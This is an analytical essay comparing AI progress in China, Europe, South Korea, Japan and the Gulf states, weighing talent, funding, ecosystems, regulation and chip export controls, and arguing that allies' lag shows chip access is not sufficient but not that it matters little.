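China trains far more researchers than Europe and increasingly keeps them, partly because of pay. Damien Ma describes pay at companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot as "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). Stan adds that Chinese AI and chip companies have been giving engineers shares to keep them.

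The conference data are a poor guide to who works at these companies, because the five Chinese institutions on the Carnegie Endowment's list of the ten largest workplaces are all universities. A better source is a June 2026 Hoover Institution study of the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose careers the researchers could trace, 145 had worked and studied only at Chinese institutions. Most of those who had moved between countries also ended up in China.

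Foreign experience still helped DeepSeek. Thirty-one people appear on all seven papers, and only ten are known to have spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. The 80 authors who had spent time at an American institution were the most cited group. The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a foreign degree. This is consistent with the Hoover Institution's figures, since people can work or study abroad without earning a degree there.

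China has 2.8 times as many NeurIPS first authors as the EU and the United Kingdom together, and 4.1 times as many of the researchers in the Carnegie Endowment's sample. But Europe still has enough researchers to staff one developer the size of DeepSeek. Its 780 first authors are more than twice the number of people who have ever been authors on DeepSeek's main papers.

Headcount alone doesn't explain the timing either. China already had 27 per cent of the top researchers in 2022, while Europe outside the United Kingdom had less than 7 per cent. Yet Mistral was slightly ahead of China on Epoch's index in mid-2024, far behind by September 2026 and probably much closer again a month later. The two workforces can't have changed nearly that quickly.

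A larger workforce helps more by supporting several strong developers at once. Suppose each team has a 20 per cent chance of getting within a few months of the frontier. The chance that at least one succeeds is

*1 − 0.8^(number of teams)*

which is 20 per cent for one team, 49 per cent for three and 67 per cent for five. The 20 per cent is invented, and real teams are not independent, since Chinese developers learn from one another's published models. But the calculation shows how three or four times as many researchers could give China a better top model without its average team being any better than Europe's. It also fits the contrast between China's several strong developers and the EU's one.

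Talent could therefore explain a large part of China's lead over Europe, especially why China has stayed so steadily near the frontier. It can't explain the large year-to-year changes in the gap between their best models, which probably depend more on money, chips and release timing.

### Researchers go where the chips are

Talent is partly a result of the other causes. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that five or ten years ago, a Chinese researcher who wanted to work at the frontier had few opportunities at home. Chinese companies now train models near the frontier, which gives researchers abroad a reason to return. The Economist finds that 28 per cent of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees had returned by 2025, up from 12 per cent in 2019. Yang Zhilin, who returned after a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, founded Moonshot in 2023.

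Access to chips only partly explains where researchers go. Dividing the earlier estimates of compute by the number of NeurIPS first authors gives almost 9,000 H100-equivalents per author in the United States, about 1,400 in Europe and about 900 in China. American companies own some of Europe's compute, so its researchers may have less access than the figure suggests. Even so, chips per person don't explain why Chinese researchers return home. Those who spoke to The Economist mentioned a strong job market, interesting opportunities and being near their families.

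The export controls may have affected where Chinese researchers chose to work. With more chips, Chinese companies could have offered better projects and attracted some of the 1,250 or so Chinese-trained researchers in the Carnegie Endowment's sample who work in the United States. Their engineers would also have had more practice with very large clusters, which they can't gain quickly if the chips arrive later. But the rivalry that led to the controls also led to tighter American visa rules and suspicion of Chinese scientists, which drove some people home. The share of Chinese-trained researchers working in China rose from 57 to 69 per cent between 2022 and 2025. That increase might have been larger or smaller without the controls.

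Matching countries on their current talent is therefore risky, as it is with current compute, because the chip ban may have changed both. If free access to chips would have raised China's score by ten points directly and by another three by bringing researchers home, comparing China with a country that has as many researchers as China has now would capture only the ten-point direct effect.

The country where researchers took their first degrees is a safer measure, because nearly everyone in the 2025 sample had started university before the controls began. China trained about nine times as many of these researchers as Europe, excluding the United Kingdom. The AI boom may have drawn more Chinese graduates into research, but the chip controls can't have caused most of China's advantage in training them.

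## Cloud companies, customers and market size

A developer with good researchers and a large cluster still has to earn back the cost of the cluster. To do that, it needs complementary businesses: cloud companies that rent it chips, software and internet companies that distribute its model, and investors who will fund its growth. It also needs a market large enough to cover the fixed cost of training. A shortage of complementary businesses shrinks that market, because a developer with no way to distribute its model can't reach most of its potential customers.

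### Spreading the cost of training

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million do. Suppose that training costs $1 billion and the model stays competitive for a year. Each customer pays $240 a year, and answering that customer's questions costs $140, which leaves $100 towards the training. Then

*customers needed to break even = training cost ÷ (yearly price − yearly running cost)*

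which is $1 billion ÷ $100, or 10 million. A developer with 50 million customers has a training cost of $20 for each and $4 billion left over for its next model. A developer with 5 million has a training cost of $200 for each and loses $500 million, although its model and prices are identical.

These figures are invented, but real training costs grew about 2.5-fold a year from 2016 to 2023, by one estimate. At that rate, the break-even point would rise from 10 million customers to 25 million after one year and more than 60 million after two, unless each customer paid more.

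A developer that spends less on training needs proportionally fewer customers to break even. Li (2026), in *China’s AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals*, suggests that leading Chinese models may cost about a tenth as much to train as foreign ones. In the example, a developer with training costs that low would break even at 1 million customers.

Investors can also fund a developer's losses for years before it breaks even. Epoch AI cites projections from December 2025 that Anthropic would lose $5.2 billion that year on revenue of $4.5 billion. By September 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion. Investors had paid for the losses because they expected a large market, and they are less likely to expect one for a company in a small country with few ways to sell abroad.

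### Europe's missing markets

The economist Bertin Martens applied this reasoning to Europe in Bruegel's *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?* (2024). The European Union had just decided to open its nine public supercomputers, built for scientific research, to AI start-ups. Martens pointed out that these machines had no more than a few thousand Nvidia chips, while Meta's largest data centre reportedly had 600,000. At $30,000 each, Meta's chips would cost $18 billion, more than twice the European network's entire budget for 2021 to 2027.

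Martens thinks more chips would not have solved the problem, because European start-ups lacked three other things. They had no large European technology company to sell their models through, as Microsoft sells AI in its office software and Google uses it in search and advertising. They also had no European cloud company of comparable size to run the models for customers, and too little private equity and venture capital at home. Martens allows that public money might replace the missing investors, but it can't supply customers. A start-up that trained its model on a public supercomputer would still have to take it to an American company to earn back the cost.

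Some of Martens's cost estimates are too pessimistic. He multiplies the $18 billion by all nine supercomputers and assumes that the chips become worthless within a year, to get a cost of $162 billion a year. Europe would need only one such cluster to train a frontier model, and the €30 billion now planned for the EU's gigafactories would more than cover its chips. CEPS (2025), another Brussels think tank, agrees that Europe needs more compute but doubts that compute alone will make it competitive.

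Martens also estimates how large an economy the AI industry needs. The estimate assumes that digital companies invest €1 trillion in a year, that this raises productivity by 3 per cent in the other 90 per cent of the economy, and that the companies keep half of the gain. Their return is 0.03 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 1.35 per cent of GDP, so they need a GDP of about €74 trillion, around four times the EU's, to recover their money. But the calculation requires the investment to pay for itself in a single year. If the gain lasted for four years, the EU alone would be about large enough.

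Events since 2024 have weakened the argument about outlets more than the rest. Martens noted that even OpenAI struggled to earn enough from its own products. Two years later, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue (the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve) of more than $100 billion, although neither had started with an established business. Both had the backing of large cloud companies, Microsoft for OpenAI and Amazon and Google for Anthropic. Their success is good evidence that a developer needs a source of computing and capital, but weaker evidence that it needs another company's customers.

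Europe does not lack customers either. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, says that Europe pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). Mensch has an obvious interest in persuading those customers to switch, but the spending shows that Europe's market is large and that American companies already serve much of it, so a European developer has to win customers from suppliers they already use.

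Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026) also notes that Europe has no major designer of AI chips and nothing like CUDA, the software that lets developers use Nvidia's chips efficiently and makes it harder for them to switch to another brand. These gaps matter for profits, since Nvidia keeps 70 to 80 per cent of the price of each chip. They do less to explain why Mistral trails OpenAI and Anthropic, because Mistral can use CUDA for free and those two companies don't have a chip business comparable to Nvidia's either.

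Some Europeans think the continent shouldn't try to reach the frontier. Martens recommended building specialised applications on other companies' models, and Bruegel's *Europe’s artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026) argues that Europe would gain most from adopting the best technology available anywhere. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has made a similar case. If European companies and governments take this advice, part of Europe's lag will come from their choice to spend money elsewhere, which is weak evidence of what they could have done with the chips.

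### Late-stage funding

Late-stage funding is the money a company raises once it has a working product and needs much more capital to expand. Prosus' *Europe* puts early-stage funding for AI companies at $4 billion in Europe and $5 billion in the United States, and late-stage funding at $12 billion and $141 billion. The American lead grows from 1.25 to 1 at the early stage to almost 12 to 1 at the late stage. Prosus invests in European technology companies and wants pension funds to do the same, so it has an interest in showing that Europe lacks late-stage funding, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

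A few enormous rounds account for much of that difference. OpenAI's $122 billion round in 2026 was ten times Prosus' figure for all of Europe. A single European developer at the frontier would make Europe's late-stage total much larger, so the funding gap partly reflects the capability gap. European companies can also raise money from abroad, and Americans lead 73 per cent of Europe's large rounds.

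China helps test how much late-stage funding explains. In 2025 Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised about 9 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) from private investors, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), a Chinese news report on research by the consultancy Rhodium Group. Mistral raised more than that in one round in September 2025. Yet the best Chinese model's lead over Mistral's best on Epoch's index grew from about 4 points in May 2025 to more than 8 in April 2026.

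In the first eight months of 2026, the same group of Chinese companies raised 179 billion yuan ($27 billion) from stock-market listings and private investors, and Moonshot's valuation rose from about $4 billion to $50 billion. These larger sums may well help the companies stay ahead of Europe, but came too late to explain how they got ahead.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea and Japan have rich economies, large technology companies and important places in the chip supply chain. Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and Japanese companies supply chip factories with machines and materials. These businesses earn a lot of money, but they don't give local AI developers cheaper Nvidia chips or more customers.

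In 2025 the South Korean government launched a competition to build a domestic model that could rival American and Chinese ones. It chose five teams and in January 2026 cut the two led by NC AI and the cloud business of Naver, an internet company. It then added a start-up, Motif Technologies, but cut it in August, as Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. The table compares the four models from the August round. Each uses only some of its parameters for any one word, which makes it cheaper to train and run. The sizes come from *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교* (서, 2026).

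| Team | Model | Parameters | Parameters used per word | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750 billion | 37 billion | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | Advanced |
| Motif | Motif 3 | 314 billion | 13 billion | Cut |
| Upstage | Solar Open 2 | 250 billion | 15 billion | Advanced |

Motif had the best model by the usual measure, the Intelligence Index. It scored 47, the highest at the time of any model from outside the United States and China, when the leading American model scored 63. Some people suspected that teams had tuned their models to the tests, but Artificial Analysis told the ministry it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation. Motif lost because 60 of the 100 points were for expert and user assessments, and the judges thought its model less usable and less widely applicable. Upstage could offer its model through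 the internet portal Daum, and SK Telecom had already put its model into large commercial services. The government had considered the same problem as Martens, and it dropped the strongest model in favour of developers that had services in which to use theirs.

The competition involved very few chips. The government supplied around 768 Nvidia B200s in the first half of 2026 and promised about 1,000 for the second half. These numbers appear to be per team. The ministry valued the support at 40 billion won (about $28 million) per team for six months, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*. If each team has 1,000 chips, that is around $6 per chip per hour, which is a believable rental price. If the three teams share them, it is almost $20. A thousand B200s equal about 2,300 H100s. Anthropic was using about 500 times that amount at the end of 2025, although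 the larger Korean companies also have their own chips.

A lead researcher at LG said that the company's model had to grow because small models alone could not close the gap with the technology giants, as 안 and 서 (2026) report in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*. That may be right at the frontier, but Motif's model scored higher than LG's with about a third as many parameters per word, so among models at this level, differences between teams can matter more than differences in size.

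Most of the 260,000 chips that Nvidia promised South Korea in 2025 are for companies. According to Nam (2026), in *Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit*, Samsung, SK, Hyundai and the government were to receive 50,000 each, which leaves 60,000 for Naver. Nvidia confirmed the plan in November 2026 after its chief executive resigned, but some people in the industry still worried that parts of it had depended only on his personal promise. The government expects the rest of its own chips by early 2027, and construction of a national computing centre for 15,000 chips began only in August 2026, according to 한 (2026), in *[현장] "AI 공급망 핵심 국가로"…정부·민간 협력 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공*.

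The government has about 10,000 chips from a 2025 budget. A vice minister said in November that they were in use, according to CNA's *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies* (2026). But Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused* reported, citing industry sources, that only 51.8 per cent were in use in September. Perhaps the vice minister was counting every chip assigned to one of the 215 approved projects, whether or not it was running. If half of the chips were idle while the competing teams had about a thousand each, part of South Korea's problem was matching chips with people ready to use them.

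Japan's industry ministry began subsidising computing for model developers in February 2024, through a programme called GENIAC. It spread the money over around 30 projects in the first two rounds. One early result was PLaMo-100B, a 100-billion-parameter model from the Tokyo company Preferred Networks. In January 2025 Japan also opened ABCI 3.0, a public supercomputer with 6,128 Nvidia H200s, according to Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. The South Korean government's chips have about three times as much processing power, but each country's total is tiny by American standards.

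South Korea probably did better than Japan more because of its researchers than its chips, since it has three times as many first authors at NeurIPS with less than half the population. It may also have benefited from concentrating its support on a few teams and regularly testing their models against the world's best. Japan's largest AI investor, SoftBank, put its money into OpenAI. These causes are hard to separate with only two countries to compare, and some Japanese developers may have been trying to make good Japanese-language business software rather than to rank highly internationally.

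South Korea is fairly strong evidence that wealth, large technology companies and the ability to buy chips are not enough to produce a frontier developer. Naver is the country's largest domestic cloud operator, and its next expansion will add 55 megawatts in 2027 and bring the site to 200 megawatts by 2028, according to Tech Times' *Naver, Nvidia Seal 1GW AI Factory Plan* (2026). Even 200 megawatts is less than 1 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity at the start of 2026.

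### China's platform companies

Several Chinese companies combine the things Martens found missing in Europe. Alibaba trains the Qwen models, runs one of the country's largest cloud businesses, designs its own AI chips and earns cash from online shopping. ByteDance runs the chatbot Doubao, which has about 380 million monthly users, and its cloud business handled almost half of the text that AI models processed on China's public clouds in 2025, according to 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*. Tencent has a cloud business, a games business and WeChat, the messaging service most of the country uses.

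A company like ByteDance can profit from a model that earns little by itself. Its video model, Seedance, made short online dramas much cheaper to produce. Producers released about 128,000 in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 33,000 in all of 2025, and made more than 95 per cent of the new ones with AI. They then advertised their dramas on ByteDance's video service, Douyin. Their advertising spending, which does not count as revenue from selling a model, peaked at around 120 million yuan ($18 million) a day.

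But owning a platform doesn't guarantee a leading model. Of the five Chinese developers ahead of Mistral in Epoch's September data, only Alibaba is a platform company, and the other four are much smaller. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* describes the smaller companies as major customers for the platforms' computing, so the platforms still matter to them. DeepSeek got its first money from its founder's hedge fund, another kind of established business.

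China's developers also have their home market largely to themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services there, because of both Chinese restrictions on foreign internet services and the companies' own policies. Developers in the comparison countries have no similar advantage. Mistral, for example, has to compete with ChatGPT in France.

Even so, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the six leading Chinese developers had about 10 per cent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The table uses 张's account of that study and Rhodium Group's figures, as reported in China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026).

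| Developer | Annualised AI revenue, mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |
| DeepSeek | $0.5–1 billion |

The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of access to their models, so they leave out much of the two companies' AI revenue. Alibaba's AI-related products brought in $1.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a rate of about $7 billion a year. Using the annual figure would raise the Chinese share from 10 to about 15 per cent, although some of the extra revenue may come from renting computing power to other developers in the table.

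Low prices explain part of the gap. Z.ai's chatbot subscription costs about 79 yuan ($12) a month, compared with $20 for ChatGPT Plus, while the share of users who pay is similar, at around 6 per cent for MiniMax's apps and 5 per cent for ChatGPT. Publishing open weights also reduces the Chinese companies' sales, because anyone with chips can sell access to the same model. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3 Flash in August 2026, 12 other companies were offering it within about a day on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. After 20 days there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai, and Z.ai's share of the model's use on OpenRouter had fallen from 88 to 22 per cent.

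Chinese developers also keep less of each sale. 凤凰网 gives a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the service) of about 65 per cent for Anthropic and 26 per cent for Z.ai. On these figures, Anthropic has about $42 billion a year left for training and other costs, compared with less than $0.5 billion for Z.ai.

China is four to seven months behind the United States, much less than it would be if current AI revenue determined who could build good models. Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 was China's best model in September, had revenue of about $1 billion a year. Cheaper training, optimistic investors and published research evidently make up for much of the shortfall in revenue. Investors value Moonshot at about 50 times its annualised revenue and DeepSeek at 163 times, compared with 21 times for Anthropic.

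Alibaba and ByteDance can draw on the whole company's revenue to fund AI. ByteDance took in about $120 billion in the first half of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻, the site that published 张's article. That is 60 times what its AI services would earn in six months at their mid-year rate. But this funding has limits. Rhodium Group expects 13 large Chinese companies to invest 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in AI infrastructure in 2026, about a sixth of what it estimates for American data centres. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had free cash flow (the cash left after investment) of 170 billion yuan in 2025, and minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Their older businesses depend on Chinese households, whose spending has slowed. Fortune (2026) describes Chinese AI companies as having a "smaller domestic profit pool."

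Rhodium Group reports that Tencent's investment fell in 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips, while Alibaba could make some of its own and had more access to data centres abroad. Tencent had the users, the cloud business and the cash to invest more.

The controls have probably both hurt and helped China's ecosystem. Developers that are short of chips can serve fewer customers, so they earn less. But *Stack battles* explains that the controls, together with Chinese subsidies, gave Huawei a captive market in which to improve its chips and software. Today's revenues, like today's compute and talent, are therefore a poor basis for matching China with another country. The size of its internet companies before October 2022 is a safer basis, and no comparison country had companies close in size to Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

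### Regulation and electricity

Many people blame Europe's lag on its rules and energy prices. *Europe's AI Dolce Vita?*, a Korea Times column, blames both, along with high taxes and divided capital markets. If rules or energy prices were the main cause, countries with lighter rules or more energy should be closer to the frontier.

Countries that regulate AI lightly also trail the United States. Prabhakar and colleagues report that Japan's 2025 AI law relies on guidance and public disclosure and has no penalties for companies, and that the United Kingdom leaves AI to the regulators of each industry. South Korea has a comprehensive AI statute, yet its models have done better than Japan's. China doesn't regulate AI lightly, and since 2023 it has required developers to register public chatbots with its internet regulator.

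The EU's AI Act doesn't fit the timing of Mistral falling behind well. Mistral was within 2.5 points of the best American model shortly before the act came into force in August 2024, and almost 12 points behind by May 2025. But the act's duties for general-purpose models applied only from August 2025. Companies may have spent money preparing for the rules or worrying about them, but reasoning models better explain such a sudden change. American developers must also follow the act when they sell in Europe, so it gives them no advantage with European customers.

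Older rules could have done more damage by weakening the ecosystem. Martens cites several studies that found the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, reduced investment in online consumer services. Fewer such services would mean less data, less cash and fewer outlets for a European AI developer. But the GDPR took effect in 2018, when Google and Facebook already dominated Europe, so it can't be the original reason the continent has no internet giants of its own.

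Expensive or scarce electricity makes Europe a worse place for data centres. Poland Insight's *Why Is Europe Losing the AI Race?*, which summarises research by the insurer Allianz Trade, counts only two areas in Europe with more than a gigawatt of data-centre capacity, compared with seven in the United States. It also puts China's operational capacity at 4.5 gigawatts, about the same as Europe's main markets combined. China's models therefore can't be better than Europe's simply because it has more operational data-centre capacity, although it may devote a larger share of that capacity to AI.

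The Gulf states have all the energy AI developers need, but their models trail Europe's. European developers can also avoid high energy prices and slow grid connections by renting chips abroad.

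## Does the lag of these countries show that access to chips matters little?

The argument that chips matter little has two premises and a conclusion:

- Europe, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states could buy advanced chips.
- Their best models trail the American ones anyway.
- Therefore, access to chips doesn't explain which country leads.

The lag of these countries shows that access to chips isn't enough by itself. It doesn't show that a country can do without access or that losing it does no harm, though people also take "access matters little" to mean those things. The argument's two premises, that these countries could buy chips and that they trail the United States, are close enough to the truth. The Gulf states have needed licences since 2023, but they had no frontier developer before that either. All of these countries trailed in September 2026, even if Google DeepMind counts as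 British.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is sufficient if it guarantees a result, and necessary if the result can't happen without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives water and oxygen as examples of necessary conditions for human life. Antarctica has plenty of both but no permanent population, so they aren't sufficient. That doesn't mean people can live without oxygen.

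Several countries have access to chips and still trail the United States in AI, which shows that access isn't sufficient to keep up. These countries can't provide evidence that access is unnecessary, because they all have it. That evidence would have to come from a country that succeeded without access.

China could show how much access to chips matters, but Chinese developers have never had to work without American chips. They have stockpiled these chips, bought weaker versions, rented them abroad and smuggled them in. FDD (2025) argues that DeepSeek's flagship models relied on American chips that were either obtained before the controls or rented. DeepSeek itself reported using H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023.

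China might eventually make enough chips of its own. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) expects Huawei to produce about 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026. But McGuire calculates that even two million Huawei chips that year would have only 4 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's output.

Even if China could do without American chips, losing them could still hinder its AI development. Kumar's *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* (2025) mainly addresses whether China needs the chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) accepts that the controls "do not create absolute barriers" but argues that they impose a burden, which falls more heavily on a whole AI industry than on any one training run.

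An example from farming shows why comparing countries with the same access to chips reveals little about how much that access matters. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) describes fowl that develop yellow shanks (lower legs) only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees yellow shanks in only one of them and concludes that the cause is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only that strain and feeds some of the birds yellow corn and the others white corn, concludes that the cause is diet.

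The United States, France, Japan and South Korea can all buy chips, so access can't explain the differences between them in AI, however much it matters. Measuring the effect of access on China would require comparing China with free access to an otherwise identical China without it.

The lag of these countries shows only that access to chips isn't enough by itself. If it showed that chips matter little, the same reasoning would show that money, talent and electricity matter little too. The Gulf states trail the United States despite their money. China trails the United States despite having more authors at the NeurIPS conference and, according to Chan, adding more than 540 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025.

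### No country has China's advantages and free access

The comparison would be more useful if one of these countries matched China in everything except access to chips. Any difference in their AI progress would then have to come from that access, by reasoning the philosopher John Stuart Mill called the method of difference. The ratings below are rough judgments of what AI developers in each place can draw on.

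| | Capital | Talent | Ecosystem | Market size | Chip access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Very high | Very high | Very strong | Very large | Free |
| China | High | Very high | Strong | Large, but prices are low | Denied or capped since 2022 |
| Europe | Medium | High | Weak | Large, but divided | Free |
| Japan | High, but much goes abroad | Low | Medium | Medium | Free |
| South Korea | Medium | Medium | Medium | Small | Free |
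| Gulf states | Very high, but much goes abroad | Low | Weak | Small | Free until 2023, then licensed |

None of the comparison countries matches China on capital, talent, ecosystem and market size together. The Gulf states have at least as much capital but few researchers. Europe comes closest overall, but it has no equivalent of Alibaba or ByteDance, and its start-ups attract little money. According to Bruegel, investors worldwide put more than $35 billion into AI start-ups in the first half of 2024, and only 6 per cent of it went to the European Union. Because Europe lacks some of China's advantages, its lag is not good evidence that access to chips matters little. It would be if Europe had them all and still trailed the United States by as much as China does.

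The United States is the only country that matches or beats China in all four and also has free access to chips, and it leads in AI. We would expect this if access mattered, but the United States also has far more capital than China, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of access to chips either.

### Binding constraints

*Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) argues that the same reforms help some countries a lot and others little because countries have different binding constraints. A binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits output now, so that more of any other input adds little. For example, if a country has very high taxes on foreign borrowing but its businesses see nothing worth investing in, abolishing those taxes could have a "minuscule effect" on growth.

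Access to chips can work in the same way. In the simplest case,

*compute a country has = the smaller of what it can finance and what it may buy*

The figures below are illustrative.

| | Can finance | May buy | Has now | Has if all purchase limits end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 5 | Any number | 5 | 5 |
| China | 30 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

Europe has 5 units of compute and China has 10, even though Europe has no limit on its purchases. Europe can't afford more than 5 units, so being allowed to buy more doesn't help it, whereas China would have 20 more units without its limit. More money would let Europe buy more chips, but China would still have 10 units. Someone who studied only Europe would correctly find that money is the problem there, but would be wrong to assume the same of China.

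The example assumes that China can finance more than it is allowed to buy. If China could finance only 8 units, a limit of 10 would have no effect, and the argument that chips matter little would be right about China. Whether the argument applies to China therefore depends on whether Chinese developers are short of chips or short of money.

FDD reports that Chinese founders blame the export controls, rather than a lack of money or engineers, for holding them back. This is weak evidence, because a company that can't raise enough money may still prefer to blame the controls. Chan thinks Chinese developers, particularly start-ups, are short of both chips and capital.

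Prices are better evidence of whether chip limits constrain a country, because nobody pays extra to get around a limit that doesn't bind. French companies don't pay a premium for permission to buy Nvidia chips. Chinese companies bought H20s in bulk even though the same processing power would have cost less than a third as much in H100s. The H20's fast memory justifies part of that premium, but the rest is hard to explain unless the companies had money they couldn't spend on better chips. The high prices of 2026 are less informative about American policy, because China's own government was also restricting imports by then.

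The binding constraint can also differ between companies. ByteDance could probably pay for many more chips than it can get, while a small start-up might run out of money first. If the United States lifted all its limits on chip sales, Chinese companies would buy chips until money became the binding constraint, as it already is in Europe.

### When engineers can make up for missing chips

Engineers can partly make up for a shortage of compute, but the example treats compute as the only thing that matters. Chan describes how Chinese developers build models that use only some of their parameters for each word, and store numbers less precisely to save memory. Some also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Very low precision makes a model worse, and distillation can improve it only so far, but these methods still support Chatham House's argument that better algorithms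 can partly replace chips.

Economists often describe inputs that partly replace one another with a formula called constant elasticity of substitution. With compute and researchers equally important, it is

*output = (½ × compute^r + ½ × researchers^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) / σ*

The elasticity σ (sigma) measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. When σ is zero, output equals the smaller input, and adding more of the other doesn't help. When σ is one, output equals the square root of their product. As σ grows without limit, output approaches their average.

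Suppose Europe has 10 units of researchers and China has 30, roughly the ratio of their NeurIPS first authors. As before, Europe has 5 units of compute with or without the limit, and China has 10 with the limit and 30 without it. The last column shows how many researchers China would need to reach an output of 30 without getting more chips.

| σ | Europe's output | China's output with the limit | China's output without it | Researchers needed instead of chips |
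|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 30 | No number is enough |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 15 | 30 | No number is enough |
| 1 | 7.1 | 17.3 | 30 | 90 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 18.7 | 30 | 61 |
| No limit | 7.5 | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The limit on chips does less harm when researchers can replace chips more easily. Lifting it triples China's output if researchers can't replace chips at all, but raises output by only half if the two are perfect substitutes. Both main conclusions of the simpler example still hold. The limit reduces China's output in every row, and Europe gains nothing from permission to buy chips it can't afford.

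More researchers can help China unless σ is zero. China strictly needs chips only if σ is one or less, because output without any compute would then be zero. If σ is higher, China could produce some output without compute. A critic of the controls could therefore be right that China doesn't strictly need chips but wrong that denying it chips does it no harm.

The formula assumes that extra compute never hurts, so it leaves out the possibility that the shortage has made Chinese engineers more inventive. The comparison countries don't settle whether it has, because although Mistral has also had few chips, nobody knows how inventive its engineers would have been with more.

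The value of σ is very uncertain. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated it from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using how much more compute per employee each company used as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The estimate was 2.58, which would make compute and researchers good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then accounted for the larger experiments that larger models require. In this version, they used the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model that a company can run, and the estimate fell to −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value near zero would mean that researchers can hardly replace such experiments.

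The data are also rough. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of their training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the findings inconclusive. It suggests giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute to see how their progress changes. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

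### The American lead over allies and over China

The comparison better supports the more modest argument that some of the American lead over China probably has causes other than chip restrictions. The United States is ahead of Europe, Japan and South Korea even though it never denied them chips, so other causes must be enough to produce a large American lead. American developers have the same investors, cloud companies and customers when they compete with China.

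Several sources lend some support to the view that access to chips matters little. Internet Governance Project (2026) argues that American politicians are so intent on holding China back that they have forgotten what created American leadership. BCG (2026) compares countries on capital, talent, intellectual property, data, energy and compute, and credits the American lead to talent and capital. Epoch AI found that Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in supercomputing, had only a marginal share of the world's AI clusters by May 2025. It attributes this largely to the growing dominance of big technology companies, most of them American.

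The timing of GPT-4 also supports the argument. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022, two months before the controls began. The controls may have made it harder for Chinese developers to catch up, but they can't explain why OpenAI was already ahead.

China's lag shouldn't all be blamed on the controls, and it might not disappear without them. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* argues that China might already lead in AI without the controls. The lag of the other countries is only weak evidence against that, because China has many of the things they lack, such as the large internet companies that Europe is short of. A shortage of capital is more likely to be a shared cause, since even China's largest companies spend much less on AI than their American rivals.

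### Why the lead has no percentage split

If the controls and a lack of capital both hold China back, and the two interact, there is no single answer to how much of the lag each one causes.

Rothman and Greenland use invented rates of head and neck cancer to show how the shares of cases due to different causes can add up to more than 100 per cent. Each year, 12 in every 100,000 people who both smoke and drink develop the disease. The rate would be 3 if they only drank and 4 if they only smoked. Smoking therefore accounts for 9 of the 12 cases, or 75 per cent, and drinking for 8, or 67 per cent. The shares add up to 142 per cent because some cases need both causes, and removing either cause would prevent those cases.

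The earlier compute example has the same problem. Suppose the United States can finance 100 units and buy as many as it likes, while China can still finance 30 but buy only 10. The American lead is 90 units. China could close it by gaining both unrestricted access and as much money as the United States, but how much of the lead each change closes depends on which comes first.

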